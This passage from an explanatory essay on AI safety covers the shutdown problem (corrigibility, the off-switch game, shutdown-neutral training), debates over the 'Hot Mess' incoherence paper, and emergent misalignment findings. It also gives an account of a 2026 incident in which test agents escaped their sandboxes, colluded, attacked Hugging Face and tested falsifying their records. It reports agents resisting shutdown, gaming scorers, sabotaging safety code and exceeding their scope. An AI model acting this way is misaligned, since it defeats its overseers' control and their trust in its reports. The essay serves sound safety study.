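| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 14 | 12 | 9.5 | **13.5** |

The agent leaves the shutdown button alone only if the reward for shutting down is close to the reward it expects from continuing. The expected reward changes as the agent works, so an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown has a reason to avoid it if its prospects improve, for example because it wins a lottery.

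A technique by Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, adjusts the compensation continually. If U_N is the score for ordinary work and U_S the score for shutting down properly, an agent that has taken action a and then sees the button pressed receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The agent's expected total is now the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no incentive to influence the press in the ways shown in the table. It still shuts down when the button is pressed, because the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press.

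However, until someone presses the button, this agent behaves exactly as if nobody ever will. So if it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, it won't make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the machines obey the shutdown button.

The agent may also press the button itself. Suppose it earns 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 points after a press, so it builds the arm. In a more serious setting, an agent could arrange to do something destructive after bad luck so that people would shut it down.

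Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might remove the incentive to build the arm, but they consider the machinery problem harder to fix. They also assume that someone can define "shut down". If an agent is constructing a building, stopping its cranes immediately might endanger people nearby, while taking down the half-finished structure could require parts of the agent to run for days.

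They reject penalizing particular ways of resisting while leaving the incentive to resist in place. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. An agent that gains from deceiving its programmers would search for kinds of deception that the penalty's definition missed.

This differs from ordinary fail-safe engineering. Westinghouse could rely on the valve alone because a hose doesn't search for a way around it. An external switch should also be enough for agents that cannot search for a way around it, but for more capable agents the incentive matters too.

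### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts with a robot whose goal is to do what is good for a particular person, but which is unsure what that is. The person cannot write down her preferences in full, but she can judge a proposed action. The robot can act without her approval, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can allow the action or switch the robot off.

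Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2:

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always decides correctly | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once because the person vetoes the action when it is bad and allows it when it is good. If U is the value of the action, the gain from waiting over the next best choice is

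Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

In the example, this is the smaller of 8 and 4. If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, whereas Soares and colleagues could at best make their agent indifferent.

The robot's incentive to allow shutdown depends on whether the person's choice gives it information about what is good for her. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, the robot would gain nothing by staying exposed to it.

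Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8(1 − e) × 10 + 0.2e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 if e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

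The designers also can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one that is too unsure often fails to pick a useful action, and the resulting loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### A robot that is certain and wrong

Suppose the robot has instead learned the wrong goal and is certain that the action is worth +10, although it is really worth −20. It calculates that acting at once is worth 10. Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is also worth 10, because the robot expects her to agree, so it gains nothing by waiting. If it estimates a 5% chance that she will wrongly veto the action, waiting is worth only 9.5, so by its own calculation it does better by disabling the switch. The robot would treat her veto as a mistake, even though she would be right.

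Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person's decision is optimal for a robot that is certain of her preferences only if she always decides correctly. The incentive to wait in the off-switch game therefore offers the least protection when the robot confidently pursues the wrong goal, as in the worst cases of goal misgeneralization.

In a related criticism in 2018, the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey showed that a robot can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if its programmers make a mistake when specifying its possible goals. The safety argument holds only if the robot's whole set of possible goals, and the probabilities it gives them, are about right. Carey preferred designs that rely on much less, such as one small module that engineers have checked.

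Another criticism is that a robot that starts out unsure may not stay unsure. With the payoffs above and a person who errs 5% of the time, the robot waits only while it puts the chance that the action is bad above about 2.6%. As it learns about her preferences, its estimate may drop below that, and it will stop waiting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another co-author of *Corrigibility*, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a related limit of their model, which assumes that the robot learns only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

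One reply is that this is harmless if the robot has learned correctly, since it will then do what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knew her preferences perfectly might lack an important fact about the world, so it could still have reason to let her intervene. New situations would also bring new uncertainty.

These replies work only if the correct goal is among those the robot considers possible. In an earlier example from Soares and colleagues, a robot has to maximize people's inner satisfaction and is unsure only about what produces it. The robot might research whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Learning more about satisfaction would not lead it to conclude that satisfaction was the wrong goal.

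The CoinRun agent differs even more from the robot in the off-switch game because, as far as anyone knows, it has no set of possible goals to be uncertain about. Designers who want a trained agent to defer for the same reasons as the robot first have to train it to represent and act on that uncertainty.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed making agents neutral about when they shut down, without requiring them to know or care what people want. Such an agent would have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. For example, if it will shut down at noon, it would prefer to write a good report by then rather than a bad one, but it would have no preference between shutting down at noon with a good report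 and shutting down in the evening with a better one.

*Corrigibility* had already tried indifference, which differs from the lack of preference that Thornley proposes. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a long run and a short run worth 1 coin. It prefers a short run worth 2 coins to the one worth 1, so it must also prefer the 2-coin run to the long one. Because one extra coin breaks the tie, Soares and colleagues needed exact compensation. Thornley's agent has no preference between the long run and either short run, so a small change in value doesn't create one. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete.

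Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a group that includes Thornley, treat an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Their training method has the agent play a series of rounds in what looks like the same situation. In round i, they multiply its reward by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is a number below 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current run length, and k is the number of available lengths. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the longer run in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while switching to the shorter run multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent has no memory of earlier rounds, so it cannot take turns between the lengths, and its best policy is to choose each one with equal probability. The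 reward also counts coins as a fraction of the most it could collect in a run of that length, so a longer run has no built-in advantage.

In an earlier paper, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Cullen and colleagues tried this with simple neural-network agents in small grids, where an agent could collect coins and press a button that delayed its shutdown. In new grids, these agents varied their run length much more than ordinary agents did, although they didn't choose evenly between run lengths. They also collected about 74% of the coins available in the time they had, compared with 64–67% for ordinary agents. The researchers think the randomness may have kept the agents from fitting their training grids too closely.

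An expanded version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one training prompt, the model writes a policy memo that could score 7 or 6 in the default time, or 10 or 8 if it asks for more time. It should choose randomly between the 7 and the 10 and avoid the other two. Before training, Qwen chose the longer time with an average probability of 99.5% and Llama with 79%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50% on new kinds of tasks, and the models almost never chose the worse option of either length.

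Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such neutrality can greatly reduce what an agent achieves. If a short run earns 1 coin and a long one earns 100, a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages about 50. Agents often should take longer to do more good. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. They have to compare agents within each run length because an agent that always went for the most coins would have to prefer longer runs. The loss disappears if the agent has no control over its run length, so it mainly affects agents that may legitimately ask for more time.

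Thorstad also doubts one of the theorems behind the proposal. Thornley shows in it that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without shutdown. Thorstad replies that the theorem does not cover what happens after someone asks the agent to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request is also evidence that continuing might be dangerous. This argument resembles the one in the off-switch game and has the same weakness, because the agent has to care about the people making the request. Thorstad thinks that those who expect agents not to care should argue for that.

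Another limit is that a neutral agent has no reason to spend effort repairing a broken off switch, because it won't use resources to hasten or delay its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents to repair such a switch or at least report it.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, propose giving an AI system shutdown as its final goal. Such a system would do useful work only as a means to being shut down. It would tend towards its safe state, like a semaphore arm that falls to "danger". It might frighten or manipulate people into shutting it down early, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this risk.

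### Whether willingness to stop generalizes

All these proposals describe an agent with a suitable attitude to shutdown. Developers would have to train that attitude, and it could misgeneralize like anything else the agent learns.

Suppose the rubbish robot's trainers taught it to halt when someone says "stop", but only said it when the robot's hands were empty. It could have learned to stop when told, or to stop when told unless it is carrying something, because both rules fit its training. If it learned the second rule, and the father in the new house sees it leaving with the bag of coats and shouts "stop", it will keep going to the bin. A switch that cuts the power to its motors would stop it whichever rule it had learned.

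Existing language models do not stop reliably. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that no model they tested complied fully in every scenario.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a formal reason to expect a trained agent to avoid shutdown in some new situations. When the agent can either shut down or move to other states it never saw in training, its training rewards don't determine the value of those states. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent could keep returning to produces another function that fits the training just as well. Under the new function, shutdown is no longer the best choice if the agent gives enough weight to the future. If there are nine states it could keep returning to, each reward function that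 favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't. If all these reward functions are equally likely, the agent chooses shutdown at most 10% of the time.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may recognize a new request as another of the same kind. He seems right that training affects behaviour in situations it did not include. But the CoinRun agent also carried a rule from training into new levels, and it was the wrong rule, "move right". Thorstad's argument removes a reason to expect agents to resist shutdown, but it does not establish that they will learn the right rule about stopping.

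Willingness to stop may be much simpler to learn than the full intended goal. To protect the coats, the robot would have to know a good deal about what families value, but "stop when told" is the same rule in every house and for every task. Trainers can also check exactly whether an agent obeyed it. Thornley's training reward likewise depends only on run lengths and task scores, so trainers don't have to specify what people value. Paul Christiano has argued that even an agent with a rough idea of what people want could understand that they want to be able to correct it. If so, developers would not have to get the main goal exactly right before relying on the agent to accept correction.

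However, an instruction that is simple for people may not be simple for a network. "Get the coin" is a short instruction, but the CoinRun agent learned something else. A network trained to stop when told could likewise learn a different rule that is about as simple, such as "stop when told, after finishing the current step". "Stop when told" is also simple only if stopping is simple. For an agent that controls cranes, stopping safely depends on what the cranes are holding, so the agent needs some of the same detailed knowledge as for its main task.

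The second test in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* provides some direct evidence. Training had offered the two language models a choice between fixed run lengths, and this test asked whether they would pay to change the *probability* of an early shutdown. In one prompt, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
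| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time on changing them | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximizes its expected score would pay to make a late shutdown more likely. A neutral model would not, since paying would leave it worse off whenever shutdown occurred. Across 500 such prompts, training lowered the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, both models were more likely to pay than not on more than half the prompts. After training, this was true on almost none of them.

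The training therefore carried over only partly to a kind of choice it had not included. A model that picks its answers at random according to these probabilities would still give something up to delay its shutdown about a quarter of the time. The models were also small and chose between written options, with no real shutdown at stake.

A shutdown mechanism that doesn't always work could still be valuable if it fails in different situations from the main goal. But the same network learns both to stop when told and to pursue the goal, so a situation unfamiliar enough to disrupt one may also disrupt the other. To find out, developers would have to test shutdown when the agent is already pursuing the wrong goal, for example by telling the robot to stop while it is carrying the coats.

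## Whether language models fail by breaking down or by pursuing the wrong goal

A robot that keeps walking to the bin when someone shouts "stop" is still competent but is following the wrong rule. Language models also fail in less orderly ways, such as losing track of a long task, contradicting themselves, or deleting a file for no reason anyone can later identify.

The difference affects which safeguards work, because comparing several runs of a model can catch scattered errors but not a wrong goal that all the runs share.

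### Bias, variance and incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each kind of failure language models show. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it reflects mistakes that the model makes consistently. Variance is how far the individual answers scatter around that average. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

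Incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. One version of the measure counts each answer as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and then works with squared distances. Hägele and colleagues mostly use a different version but report that the two behave alike. With squared distances, four imaginary models would score as follows:

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
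| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row has the highest incoherence because it usually gets the question right, even though it makes the same mistake whenever it errs. The measure therefore depends much more on whether a model fails on every attempt at a question than on whether its failures resemble each other.

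### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models in summer 2025, and several sizes of Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and fixed bugs in real software by writing code that had to pass a set of tests (SWE-bench). They also answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept being switched off.

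The clearest result across these tasks is that incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning is more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer attempts were considerably more incoherent. However, setting a larger reasoning budget in advance slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

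The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance at every difficulty level, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias. Gemma 3 followed the same pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 did not.

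Averaging o4-mini's answers on GPQA reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. So comparing copies is more useful for a language model, which usually samples its answers at random, than for a policy that always gives the same output for the same input. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is impractical for agents acting in the world, because they usually cannot undo an action and try again.

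### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues asked whether a network first learns the right objective or first learns to pursue an objective reliably. They used a function with a single lowest point, b:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position in four dimensions, and the matrix A makes the function much steeper in some directions than in others, like a long, narrow valley. The researchers ran a standard optimization program from 20,000 random starting points, using steps of fixed length to minimize the function. They trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step from the current position. Then they ran each network on its own for 2,048 steps and measured where it ended up.

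Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Small networks followed the path for a while and then got stuck. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps towards it.

This experiment is weaker evidence about wrong goals than it looks. The training paths all led to the lowest point of the function, so the networks had no proxy goal to learn instead. The networks also did not choose their steps at random, so the variance appears to come from the different starting points. If a network always stopped a little short of the lowest point, its end points would be scattered on every side of that point, and most of its error would count as variance even though it was doing the same thing each time.

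### The prediction of industrial accidents

From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably do so inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. In their summary of the paper, they compare such failures to industrial accidents, giving the example of an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

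They make an exception for goals that developers choose badly. They divide bias into two parts:

Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec)

The first part is the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. More capable models may shrink both the variance and the first part, but capability does not correct a wrong reward, so the second part could eventually dominate. The paper therefore recommends relatively more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend.

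Goal misgeneralization belongs in the first part, since the training feedback was correct. But it shows up only where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. Testing the CoinRun agent on its training levels, for example, would have revealed hardly any bias. The benchmarks in *The Hot Mess of AI* have well-defined right answers, but nobody built them to separate an intended goal from a proxy. They measure how models fail at questions they are trying to get right, not whether models pursue a proxy.

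### Critics of the measure

A critic who posts as RobertM makes a related objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that a small network that cannot follow the optimizer's path has a large bias because it lacks ability, so the bias is not evidence of what the network would tend to do if it were able. He concludes that the experiment provides almost no evidence about far more capable systems. He also objects that incoherence measures only variance's share of total error. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as almost entirely incoherent, and he questions why that should be reassuring.

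Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, considers that model much better to have, because any goal it pursued against its training would differ between copies and over time. He trusts measured trends more than thought experiments to predict the errors of very capable systems. He also thinks that RobertM confuses the number of errors with their composition. AI companies work hard to reduce the total, but they make no comparable effort to change how that total divides into bias and variance.

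This is a fair defence of measuring the composition of errors, but it does not answer the objection that an error on a science question may have nothing to do with a goal. In the comments on RobertM's post, the researchers behind the paper conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and revised the summary.

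*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* casts doubt even on the result about reasoning length. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not rule this out. The correlation would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence about the models.

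### Whether inconsistent failure is safer

Inconsistent failures can still kill people, as can the failures Paul Christiano calls "benign". RobertM quotes an early version of the authors' summary, which conceded that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI".

There is also an engineering reason for caution, because a confused language-model agent, unlike a broken machine, can still act. It keeps its passwords, its tools and its ability to write working commands, and it may use them on the wrong folder.

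*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that inconsistent failures are the more pressing danger for now, because many people are already giving badly constrained agents real work. It distinguishes agents that lose track of an earlier warning during a long task, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that have the information and still choose wrongly. Researchers could test for the first by repeating the warning just before the decision, and for the second by prompting the agent to ask for more information. Failures that persist through both tests would suggest a problem with the agent's values. The post predicts that these will be rare, but it reports no results from the proposed tests.

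Scattered failures are easier to guard against than consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, because a second sample, a delay or a confirmation step has a reasonable chance of catching an action that the agent would not choose again.

### Models that turned broadly harmful after narrow training

Research on "emergent misalignment" has produced failures that look less like confusion. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that contained a security hole and did not mention it. When they asked the retrained model eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as recommending dangerous acts to people who were bored or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers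 had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

The misalignment does not seem to result from the extra training damaging the model. The scoring partly rules this out, because a second model rated each answer for coherence as well as alignment, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from open models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. Up to 40% of their answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent. Earlier open models trained on insecure code gave only 67% coherent answers, with a much lower rate of misalignment. If damage caused the misalignment, one would expect these less coherent models to be misaligned more often.

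In the first study, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same kind of insecure code, but with requests in which the user asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. The code was equally insecure in both cases, but the assistant harmed a user who trusted it only in the original training data, and the model seems to have generalized from that.

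It is harder to say whether this is pursuit of a wrong goal. The answers were mostly short, so they show that the models could still write fluently and stay on a theme, but not that they could carry out a long plan. The models also gave acceptable answers most of the time. If we count each answer as acceptable or misaligned, a model that gives a misaligned answer to a question 20% of the time has an error of 0.2, of which 0.04 is bias and 0.16 is variance. Its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is therefore 0.8. By the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, this would be mostly an inconsistent failure, even though the misaligned answers clearly resemble one another.

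It also does not fit neatly into the definitions of goal misgeneralization. Those require correct feedback in training, but this model was trained to hide security holes from its users, which no developer would want. Still, the training data did not require the model to say anything about enslaving humans. The data was consistent with both a narrow habit of writing insecure code and a broad habit of harming users, and the model partly learned the broad one. The best description may be that the model learned a bad habit from bad data and generalized it too far.

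*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a similar sequence in a more realistic experiment at Anthropic. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where such cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to help with the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The flawed reward explains the cheating but not the sabotage, which training never rewarded and which depended on how the prompt described the cheating.

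### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each task required an agent to exploit one specified weakness in a program and bring back a secret code, or "flag", as proof. Hundreds of these agents escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The main account of what the agents did and thought is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

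ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. Agents given such a task usually started looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that produced the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation.

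They did not use it because they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Instead, they spent the next few days trying to make a false solution look genuine, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to METR, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about, so they could have handed in the flag.

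The agents still showed a great deal of skill. One sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents split up and passed on. They agreed on signals for claiming, pausing and vetoing work, and built tools for one another. Some risked their own task to run experiments that could help the rest. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, however long it ran.

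The agents also wasted effort. They got into conflicts, some crashed their own runs, and by 13 July they had found no general way to fool the scorer. Even so, their behaviour resembles that of MCAS on the 737 MAX, which acted consistently on a false sensor reading, rather than that of an incoherent system that gets distracted from its task.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the research on cheating would be useful to all of them and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, and a simple extension of the trend in *The Hot Mess of AI* would have predicted scattered behaviour at that length.

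The 90% is not quite comparable with repeated attempts at a test question, because the agents were reading each other's messages, and one confident proposal could draw in hundreds of them. The board may have worked like the error correction that Hägele and colleagues expect to reduce incoherence, with each agent's plans keeping the others on course. The figure also covers only agents that had found the board, a small part of those that OpenAI launched. At least one of them refused, and the LessWrong discussion of the report quotes it calling the activity malicious in its reasoning.

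METR's account also has weaknesses. The investigators had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, or described their motives too charitably. Some records were also unreliable, because in about 7% of the transcripts agents had tested a way to make the record show a different action from the one they had taken. METR found only small tests of this but could not rule out larger ones.

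### What stopped the agents

No safeguard halted the attack at its peak on 11 July. Early the next day, a large share of the runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified. METR does not know why. By then, the attack had yielded little that helped with the scorer. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July, but the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that.

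Hugging Face could cut the connection without knowing what the agents were trying to achieve, as with the cutout switches on the 737 MAX. OpenAI could have acted earlier. It missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May.

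In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI claims that its product guardrails would have recognized the attack as unsafe. It had reduced the safeguards in these tests to measure what the models could do. METR also thinks the usual filters on hacking would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not investigate this. If so, monitors could have caught the failure from the agents' actions, even if the agents seemed to pursue a goal coherently.

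### Wrong goal or flawed reward

The incident was clearly a case of redirected function. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Neither that description nor the published reports fully explain why the agents pursued the wrong end.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, list the incident under specification gaming or reward hacking, because the agents pursued a passing score without doing the task. The label fits the agents' behaviour, but an agent can learn to pursue a score in at least two ways.

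- Training may have rewarded cheating. If earlier versions passed tasks by cheating and the scorer accepted it, the feedback was wrong, and the model learned what it was taught. This would be a flawed reward.
- Training may have rewarded only honest solutions. "Solve the task" and "get the scorer to accept your answer" would then have earned the same reward, as long as every task had a solution. An impossible task separates the two, like the coin that is no longer by the wall. This would be goal misgeneralization.

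The agents' willingness to help each other may have a separate cause. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the models to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The models may have learned to help any agent that asks, instead of only those they were supposed to work with. That would also be goal misgeneralization, and it could have happened even if the scoring of the hacking tasks was at fault. METR did not investigate this possibility.

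Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the system be able to do the intended task. No agent could have done the impossible tasks as written, but many were very confident that theirs was impossible, so they could presumably have reported this and stopped. More of them might have done so if given an explicit option to quit, which made language-model agents safer in the quitting study.

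Some agents risked their own tasks, which seems to count against the idea that each was simply maximizing its score. But agents that had already seen a flag by cheating believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and told some of them they had no score to lose. From the outside, such an agent may look like it is loyal to its group or like it has run out of better options.

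To decide between these explanations, investigators would need to know what training rewarded. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's general proposals for such inquiries include examining whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. An answer could take weeks or months.

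Researchers could test directly for goal misgeneralization by training a language model with feedback they had checked, on tasks where two goals earn the same reward, and then giving it many attempts at tasks where the goals conflict. If the model skilfully pursued the unintended goal on nearly every attempt, it would show goal misgeneralization with little incoherence. The 2026 experiment by Slutzky and colleagues with safe and unsafe teachers comes close to this test. Testing the Hugging Face agents this way would be harder because OpenAI has deactivated the model behind most of the attack and restricted access to it. METR could not run the model even during the investigation.
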